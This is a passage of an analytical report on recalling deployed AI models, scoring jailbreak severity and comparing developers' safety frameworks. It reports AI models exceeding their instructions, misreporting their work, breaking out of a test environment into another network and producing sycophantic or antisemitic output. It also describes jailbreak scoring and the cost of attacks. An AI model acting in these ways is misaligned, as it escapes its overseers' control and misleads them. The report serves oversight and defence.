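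| Case | Trigger | Time to act | Scope | Condition of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Complaints about inaccurate images | About three weeks after launch | Images of people, for all users | Significant improvement and extensive testing by Google |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Sycophantic answers | Two days after full release to a partial fix, three to the start of the rollback | The whole update, for all users | None for this update; new tests for later ones |
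| Grok's replies on X, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts by the chatbot | 16 hours after the faulty update | Grok's replies on X | Removal of the faulty instructions |
| Grok's image tools, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people, including children | At least 8 days to the first limit and 13 to the second, counted from 1 January | First non-paying users on X, then edits of real people in revealing clothing for everyone | None stated |

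In all four cases the trigger was a problem that ordinary users could see and complain about. A jailbreak used in private to plan an attack would draw no public complaints, so these cases are poor evidence of how fast a developer would respond to that kind of misuse. Where return was conditional, the developer set the condition and judged whether it had been met.

### Decisions before general release

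A developer that finds the danger before general release will disappoint far fewer users by acting on it. It can cancel or postpone the launch, or it can stage access by releasing the model to a small vetted group first and to wider groups later. Anthropic chose staged access for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026.

Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It gave the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google planned to use these testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before widening access. Kanchwala's (2026) *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports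 that paying API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next. At launch, Google gave no date for general release.

OpenAI went further two days earlier, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

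The two companies' different decisions make sense given their different concerns. Google feared that the wrong people would use Argon, and it could reduce that risk by choosing the users. OpenAI was worried about the model's own behavior. A model that exceeds its instructions can do damage even when a trustworthy person is using it, so vetting users would have helped much less.

Scientists who commented on OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout mostly welcomed it but didn't want such choices left to companies. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, and asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. His warning applies equally to repairs after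 release, such as the new classifier for Fable 5.

Cancelling a launch directly slows the pace of releases. Staged access makes later corrections easier because the developer already knows who its users are. But developers still need to be able to correct a model after release, because testing beforehand can miss faults, as OpenAI's did with the GPT-4o update.

### Why developers act too late or too broadly

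A developer that withdraws a model loses income during the outage, and customers who move to a competitor may not come back. Its reputation suffers when customers' products break. It may also breach its contracts if they promise a minimum level of availability with no exception for emergencies. O'Brien and colleagues expect these consequences to make developers hesitate in an emergency and, well before one, to build inadequate tools or set too high a threshold for using them.

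Competition also discourages developers from withdrawing an unsafe model. A cautious developer bears the cost of withdrawal, while a less cautious one may keep a similar model on sale and take its customers. The cautious developer may also doubt that withdrawal will do much good if it expects open-weight models to reach the same abilities soon.

The GPT-4o rollback shows that a developer can act even when a model has many users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, yet OpenAI began the rollback within three days of completing the release. But it had an earlier version ready, so users lost little. OpenAI might have taken longer if its only option had been to switch ChatGPT off.

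xAI was slower over Grok's images, and lost revenue doesn't fully explain why. Its first restriction let paying subscribers keep the image tools, so it sacrificed no subscription income. The company had at first answered journalists' questions with only the words "legacy media lies", Kurtenbach reports. A developer that doesn't accept that anything is wrong will act late however cheap the correction is.

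Developers act too broadly mainly when they can't separate dangerous users from the rest. They usually know whether a user pays and roughly where that user is, and xAI relied on both. It said that limiting image tools to subscribers would help it hold abusers accountable, and it used location to block images where the law forbade them. Storey points out in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that users can get round such blocks with a VPN, which disguises their location. Payment and location also don't reveal a user's intentions or, as Anthropic found in June, nationality.

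Even a well-chosen allowlist of customers may not be enough. In the leaked-weights scenario, the developer considers letting approved customers keep access to its hosted model. It decides against this because people with the leaked model could hack into those customers' accounts and continue their attacks from them.

### Fallback models and tested plans

A fallback is whatever a customer uses when the model is unavailable. For customers whose work affects safety, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a place on the allowlist, an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. They advise developers to write fallbacks into customer contracts, along with an exception to availability guarantees, so that nobody can press a developer to bring back a dangerous model early. The developer then has less to lose by correcting a model and less reason to delay.

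Fallbacks also allow narrower corrections. Fable 5 already passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic can restrict one kind of request without withdrawing the model from anyone. But a fallback can fail if customers neglect the backup they agreed to maintain, or if an earlier model has the same fault as its successor. The framework suggests that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

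An incident plan specifies in advance what evidence calls for each measure and who may order it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for shutdown. The low threshold lets the developer act early on weak evidence. If a false alarm leads it to add a filter, some users lose a few answers, whereas a mistaken shutdown takes the model away from everyone. However, if there are too many false alarms, staff learn to ignore them.

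One scenario, in which a model hijacks other users' requests, shows why a response plan needs testing. Between 1 and 2 am, about 15% of the model's answers have nothing to do with the question. Most answers go straight to other software, so users see only about a tenth of the bad ones. Even if users reported every bad answer they saw, the complaint rate would be only 1.5%. The automatic shutdown triggers at 3%, which complaints can't reach until about 30% of answers are bad, and that takes up to another hour. A developer that rehearsed this case would discover the delay and could lower the threshold or check answers directly.

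The automatic shutdown leaves the model running for a small group of essential customers, who keep getting wrong answers. By 5 am the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the plan lets the team's leader shut the model down completely without them. There is some real-world evidence that preparation saves time. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said preparation had helped the company cut red tape when it repaired its Bing chatbot after user complaints.

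Better ways to correct deployed models could also encourage riskier launches. O'Brien and colleagues worry that competition will lead developers to play down risks so they can release models earlier, and then rely too heavily on fixing problems afterwards. They say the size of this effect is unclear, since some developers have delayed models for safety testing while others have rushed them out. If the effect is large, being able to recall models easily would speed up releases.

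## How can the severity of a jailbreak be scored?

A developer that reserves shutdown for the most serious faults needs a way to identify them. In June 2026 Anthropic called the jailbreak of Fable 5 minor and the White House called it serious, and they had no scale that both accepted. Two draft scales have appeared since. Anthropic published its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the start of July, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November.

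Both resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how hard the attack is and how much damage it can do. Jailbreaks are harder to rate. One reason, according to Kumari in *Explained*, is that a prompt that fails once may succeed when an attacker changes or repeats it. The damage also depends on what the model can do once its safeguards fail, so the same jailbreak can be harmless on one model and dangerous on another.

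### What Fable 5's classifiers should block

Judging a jailbreak starts with what the safeguards should stop. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems to test them, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
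| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

Finding software flaws appears in two of these categories, depending on whether other models can find the same flaws. So when a competitor releases a better model, some requests drop from high risk to low risk, even though neither Fable 5 nor the requests have changed. The CJS scale relies on the same comparison.

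### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Scoring begins with capability gain, which Anthropic measures against what attackers already have, such as scanners and public exploit kits. The top score on this axis, 4, goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-quality work or significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those three.

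If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, which Anthropic also labels "Informational", no matter how easy the jailbreak is to use or how many people know about it.

Otherwise the scorer next rates breadth, the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. A broad technique lets an attacker hit many targets and is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

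The last two axes concern how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. Ease of weaponisation measures how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A published technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

Anthropic separates capability gain, which concerns expertise in hacking, from ease of weaponisation, which concerns expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chat window, but that gives beginners only what every professional already knows, would score low on capability gain and high on ease of weaponisation.

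The scorer then adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below and calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Adding makes sense on such a scale, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. Suppose every point on every axis multiplies the risk by the same factor, k. A jailbreak with scores g, b, w and d on the four axes then has a risk proportional to

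k^(g + b + w + d) = k^g × k^b × k^w × k^d

Anthropic doesn't give this formula, but it helps explain the stopping rule. A score of zero on one axis makes that axis's factor 1, so the product of the other factors doesn't change. Without a separate rule for capability gain, a widely known, easy jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still get a fairly high total.

Even with that rule, the sum has the drawback that points on one axis can make up for points on another. A jailbreak that gives attackers expert-level help, but is narrow, laborious and secret, scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. One that gives them very little help and scores 1 on every axis also totals 4, though the two probably deserve different responses.

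Anthropic provides for some of these cases in the last step, where the final level may be set higher than the provisional level but never lower. Its reasons for raising the level include a single output severe enough to need its own response, a fault that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other known ones. The rule prevents a developer from lowering a high score after working it out, but not from entering low scores to begin with.

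Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used by many Java programs. An attacker who got a program to log a specially written line of text could take over the server. Anthropic scores three hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds the flaw. Two are set in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and assume that no other tool can find it, so the jailbreak rates as more severe. The third is set today, when every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0, even though the model does essentially the same thing in all three cases.

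Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS score of 10 that it received in 2021, because CVSS measures the danger to someone who hasn't installed the patch, and that danger has changed little. The CJS scale instead measures how much the model adds to the danger, and for Log4Shell a model now adds nothing.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by June 2026, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that the Forum's framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

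The framework has four ratings, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Adding the severity and likelihood scores gives a final rating from low to critical.

| Rating | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools can do | Abilities similar to those of a model running without safeguards |
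| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

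The Forum's rating differs most from the CJS scale in its use of capability gain, which sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. When the gain is zero, the ceiling has much the same effect as Anthropic's stopping rule, but it can also limit the rating of a jailbreak whose gain is small. The floor should keep a high-gain jailbreak from being rated near the bottom just because it is narrow or hard to find. The two jailbreaks that tie at 4 on Anthropic's sum would then get different ratings. Anthropic's floor is instead the total of all four scores, and it only limits the scorer's later adjustments.

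The two scales also define the top of the capability-gain axis differently. Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model running without safeguards. The Forum's definition works well for the most capable model on the market, where a complete bypass gives attackers something new. For a weaker model, the two ends of the Forum's axis can conflict. A complete bypass restores everything the model can do, which suggests a 3, but other tools can already do all of it, which suggests a 0. The ceiling only makes sense if the score in such cases is 0, and the Forum could usefully state this in a final version.

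The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored 0 can still be harmful, and it leaves such cases to a platform's usage policies and to standard security ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of jailbreaking a model to flood a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals already sell that service, so an attacker gains nothing from the jailbreak unless the model does it better. The same reasoning can apply to several of the uses that Anthropic prohibits outright. For example, a jailbreak that got ordinary ransomware out of Fable 5 would be a clear failure of the safeguards but could still be rated CJS-0.

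### Scoring the June finding

Based on Anthropic's own test results, the jailbreak that led to the June order scores zero on both scales. In those tests, weaker models could produce everything in Amazon's report, so the capability gain is zero and the other three ratings don't change the score.

The result changes completely if the technique also works on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, which is close to what officials believed. An illustrative scoring on the Forum's ratings shows how much the two positions differ.

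| Rating | On Anthropic's test results | If the technique also works on flaws only Mythos 5 can find |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3, because the attacker gets close to what Mythos 5 can do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | No effect | 1 or 2, because it works on many targets but only for finding and exploiting flaws |
| Ease of deployment | No effect | 1 to 3, depending on how much skilled prompting the technique needs |
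| Ease of discovery | No effect | 1 or 2, because specialists found it within days of the launch |

The CJS scale produces a similar gap. Under the unfavourable assumption, capability gain would be at or near 4. Breadth would be above zero, since the technique had worked on more than one vulnerability. Discoverability would be 0 if only Amazon knew the technique and kept it confidential, but should be higher if five other companies had found it too. Press accounts differ on which is true.

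A shared scale would have narrowed the June dispute, though not ended it. Whether the finding was trivial or grave depends on one number, capability gain, which the parties could have agreed to measure by trying the technique on a set of hard targets.

Anthropic's stopping rule makes that measurement easy to skip. Breadth covers whether a technique works on other targets, but a scorer who has entered zero for capability gain stops before assessing it. A powerful jailbreak could therefore be rated CJS-0 because the researcher happened to demonstrate it on an easy flaw. Someone could still raise the level, but only if they already suspected that the rubric underestimates the real risk. It would be safer to require a test on hard targets before anyone records a zero.

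### The moving baseline

Capability gain is measured against the other tools an attacker could use, so the baseline rises as those tools improve. This is useful because withdrawing Fable 5 would greatly harm its users and barely hinder attackers if several other models would give them the same help. A scale fixed to the tools of 2021 would still treat a model that finds Log4Shell as a serious threat.

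Anthropic adds that when many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, because defenders can then fix it. The security community has long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic quotes the US government making the same point. But this argument applies to only part of what the scale covers. If every model can write ransomware, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to write it scores low only because attackers can get it from other models, and defenders gain much less than they do from finding flaws.

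A more serious objection is that each release lowers the scores of jailbreaks of the next model. Suppose one developer launches the first model able to find a certain class of flaw. A jailbreak that gives access to this ability scores high. Six months later, a second developer launches a model with the same ability and equally weak safeguards. A jailbreak of either model now adds nothing to what attackers can get from the other, so both score zero, even though attackers are better off than before the first launch. The zeros are correct in the sense that withdrawing either model alone would achieve little, but scoring jailbreaks one at a time can't show that withdrawing both would achieve a lot.

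If recalls depended on these scores, the first developer to reach a new ability would face a much higher risk of recall than those that followed. That might slow the leaders down, and it might also encourage every developer to let someone else go first, or to launch quickly once someone has. The standard would also loosen with each generation of models without anyone deciding to change it.

The score therefore depends heavily on which tools count as available. Most frontier models have their own safeguards, so an attacker may have to jailbreak them too. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a non-profit that tests AI security, warns that attackers refused by one model can try another. If the baseline includes whatever attackers can get by jailbreaking the most poorly guarded model, one careless developer lowers the severity scores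 for jailbreaks of every other developer's models. If the baseline excludes such models, a developer could have to withdraw a model over something attackers can easily get elsewhere.

An older scoring system avoids this problem by ignoring the attacker's alternatives. 0DIN, which pays researchers for finding vulnerabilities in AI models, rates a jailbreak from 0 to 10 with a formula set out in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

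score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of AI companies whose models the technique defeats, and BM is the share of models. RT is the share of subjects, such as different kinds of forbidden content, to which it can be adapted. FD measures how faithfully the answers deliver what the attacker wanted. The technique in the worked example defeats seven of ten models, which come from three of five companies. It works on two of three subjects and achieves 80% fidelity, which gives it a score of 6.95. If it defeated every model and nothing else changed, it would score 8.4.

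On Anthropic's scale, the same spread across models could lower the score, because an attacker could get the output from any of them. 0DIN's score is more useful for finding weaknesses shared across the industry. Anthropic's comparison with other tools is more relevant to deciding whether to withdraw a particular model, provided somebody also tracks how far the baseline has moved.

A standard could score jailbreaks against the tools available on a fixed date and update that date once a year, so that a new release would not immediately lower the scores of jailbreaks in competing models. The standard would then sometimes require action over abilities that had become common since the last update. Alternatively, scorers could publish two ratings for each jailbreak, one against today's tools and one against those of a fixed reference year. If the first rating was low and the second high, regulators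 would know that the danger had spread across the industry and that recalling a single model would no longer help.

### Who scores, and who settles disputes

Anthropic set the baseline for the June finding itself. It chose the comparison models, ran the tests and reported that the weaker models "could" identify the vulnerabilities, without saying how often they succeeded. Anthropic's own scale gives a jailbreak fewer points if only some of its outputs work, so a weak model that finds a flaw once in a hundred attempts shouldn't count as equal to one that finds it every time. A fair baseline would need a fixed list of models and tasks, and a rule on how many attempts each model gets.

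Developers benefit from low scores, while researchers hoping for a reward or recognition benefit from high ones. The same conflict exists in software security, where companies often rate the flaws in their own products. But the US government's National Vulnerability Database has long published its own ratings for many of those flaws, so outsiders can at least see when the two disagree. Jailbreaks have no equivalent database. Anthropic invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies, and reviews the submissions itself.

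Some jailbreaks may be found but never scored. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the jailbreaks they discover. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which looks for jailbreaks, so he has both experience of the problem and a stake in it. If the paper is right, a recall system that relied on scores would miss dangerous jailbreaks that researchers had found but not reported.

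The Frontier Model Forum is one candidate to do the scoring. According to its *Progress Update*, members already exchange collections of jailbreaks confidentially, and they could use these to test every member's models against the same techniques. But all six members sell AI products, and Meserole's list didn't include xAI or any of the Chinese developers, whose models are also part of the baseline. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, doesn't sell models and has already tested Fable 5's safeguards. But the department also issued the June order, so a developer might not accept CAISI as neutral.

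Anthropic's draft does not specify who settles disagreements. Its rule that a level may rise but never fall is a sensible protection against wishful thinking within one company, but in a standard shared with governments it would favour whoever was most worried. An official who thought the rubric had underestimated the June finding could have raised it from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and Anthropic could not have lowered it again. A shared standard would have to specify who may raise a level, on what evidence, and whether the developer may ask for a second test.

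### From a score to a recall

No score on either scale currently triggers a restriction or a recall. A developer could give a jailbreak the highest score and keep the model on sale without breaking any rule in Anthropic's draft. The scales are still useful for other purposes. Anthropic wants its scale to help companies and governments discuss the risks of jailbreaks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*), and Kumari explains that the Forum's ratings help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first.

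The nearest thing to a trigger is a promise Anthropic made on 30 June, when it first outlined the scale. It said it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It didn't say what the mitigations would be, or whether they might include limiting access. The jailbroken model would presumably stay in service until Anthropic had confirmed the severity.

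Anthropic's example of such a case is a jailbreak that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. The four axes measure what a technique could do, not whether an attack is under way, so a technique in active use may score no higher than one that only a researcher has tried. Kumari reports that Microsoft, a member of the Forum, thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A recall rule probably needs to consider both potential and actual harm. Waiting for damage would be too slow for the worst jailbreaks, but evidence of a real attack should count for more than a laboratory demonstration.

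Software security has faced the same gap between rating a flaw and deciding what to do about it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two other systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) takes an organisation through a short series of questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The answers lead to a decision, such as to keep watching or to act at once, and a recall criterion would have to lead to one too.

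Severity alone can't determine whether to recall a model, because the speed of repair also matters. A recall would achieve little if the developer can block a CJS-4 jailbreak within an hour, but it may be the only choice for a CJS-3 jailbreak that isn't expected to be repaired for months. Anthropic's scale counts slow repair only as a reason to raise the level, so the final number combines severity with repair time. A recall rule would work better if it treated them separately, for instance by requiring a restriction when a jailbreak stays above a certain level for longer than a set number of days. A developer could then estimate before a launch how likely a recall was and how long it would last.

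Both scales cover only cyber misuse. They would be difficult to extend to biological weapons, where capability gain is much harder to measure. Anthropic could ask eight models for the same exploit and check whether the code worked, but nobody can safely check whether a recipe for a pathogen works. Scorers would have to rely on expert opinion or harmless substitutes.

The scales also assume that an attacker wants something from the model. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and entered another company's network, there was no attacker whose gain could be scored. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to exceed its instructions, which can cause harm without a jailbreak.

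## Do developers agree on when a model is too dangerous to offer?

The harm from a jailbreak depends on the underlying model, so developers also have to decide how much dangerous ability to release and with what protection. They set this out in safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks. Most of these frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

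At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The developers largely agree on which risks to worry about, but much less on where the limits should be. Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

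### The thresholds compared

The entries below for Anthropic come from the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Those for OpenAI come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company began rewriting in summer 2026. The entries for the other three developers follow the versions METR compared.

| Developer | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold | What crossing it requires |
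|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe; a higher threshold covers novel weapons | None | Safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses at the higher threshold |
| OpenAI | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work without human help | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
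| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Mitigations, and a halt if the ability appears before they are ready |
| Meta | Uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario, such as low-skilled groups making known weapons | Uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | An end to development if Meta can't mitigate the risk |
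| xAI | A limit on answers: fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | The same limit | Release only within the limit; METR lists no condition for halting development |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds for biology are nearly the same. Several developers measure biological ability against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best models of 2023. The draft jailbreak scales, however, compare a jailbreak with today's tools. A model can therefore stay above a developer's threshold for years while jailbreaks of it score lower and lower.

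Developers disagree much more about cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so Mythos 5 crossed none despite its hacking skill, although METR lists cyber operations among the risks in an earlier version of the policy. Anthropic still chose to restrict the model for that launch. OpenAI might have had to halt development of a model with similar skills.

All five developers decide internally whether a model is too dangerous to offer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final judgement on risk. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can't stop a launch by withholding its advice, but OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

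Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need. It must also get one if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests it.

### Withdrawing a deployed model

These limits apply mainly before release. METR identifies nine common elements in the frameworks. Two of them are conditions for stopping a planned deployment, which nine of the twelve frameworks contain, and conditions for stopping development, which eight contain. None of the nine elements concerns withdrawing a model that customers already use.

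Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's framework has a withdrawal clause. The closest Anthropic comes is a general statement that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to "validate the information being received and review the sufficiency of our safeguards". It can fast-track urgent cases, but it sets no deadline and doesn't commit to restricting the model during the review.

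xAI came closer in its framework of August 2025. It allowed for a complete but temporary shutdown if keeping a system running would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe.

Anthropic previously had a firmer rule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would withdraw a deployed model and replace it with a less capable one if the model had crossed a threshold and the company couldn't adequately protect it. The model could return once the required safeguards were in place. That rule had a trigger and a condition for return, which the June order lacked. Anthropic had dropped the rule by the time of the order, so it had no published recall criterion of its own to compare with the government's.

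### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic dropped the rule when it replaced its safety policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set out the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level of capability to keep the risk acceptable, and committed the company to pausing if it didn't have them. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it would no longer keep its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

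Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, it says, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

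Both promises cover only models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress driven by AI itself. They don't cover a model that is dangerous only because of its skill in biology or hacking.

The promises leave a gap even for the models they cover. Suppose Anthropic has such a model and a competitor with poor safeguards is a month behind. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and its competitor isn't safe. Anthropic could still choose to wait. If it goes ahead and relies heavily on the comparison with its competitor, the risk report must explain the comparison, and Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

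The change damaged trust in voluntary commitments. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic's defenders reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Critics answer that the pause commitment read as unconditional. The defence is fair as far as the rules go, but it also means the commitment was weakest when a developer facing intense competition would be most tempted to skip a pause.

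OpenAI has a different kind of competitor clause, which lets it lower its safeguards in a risk area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

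The conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the worst developer's, but they allow it to come close. Suppose three developers with identical clauses have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with safeguards rated 3. The three may then lower theirs to just above 3. The condition about overall risk protects less than it seems to, because the weaker the fourth developer's safeguards are, the less the others add to the danger by relaxing their own.

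The argument for such a clause is the same as for scoring capability gain, namely that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the clause would be hard to combine with a common recall standard, because whether a model was safe enough to stay on sale would depend partly on what a competitor had released. That judgment could change overnight without any change to the model, and a developer facing a recall could defend itself by pointing to a competitor's more dangerous model.

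Anthropic's argument about careless competitors supports a shared rule at least as well as it supports Anthropic dropping its own rule. Anthropic seems to agree, since it writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, decide which must make a case for safety, and judge whether the case is good enough.

### How far apart the developers are

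*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, compares twelve written frameworks by scoring them on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the whole process.

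Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, so a common standard could go well beyond most current policies without requiring anything new. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. In risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 28%, which suggests that copying competitors would help much less there.

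All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. This makes it hard for an outsider to predict when a company would act, for example by recalling a model, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

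The scores have limits, several of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measure what a company has written, which may differ from what it does. They depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. Anthropic's score of 34% also predates its February 2026 rewrite.

FAR.AI, the non-profit that warned about attackers moving to weaker models, tested the safeguards of four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It used a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques to run several hundred thousand prompts against them under the same conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find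 a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for one that worked in every area tested; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

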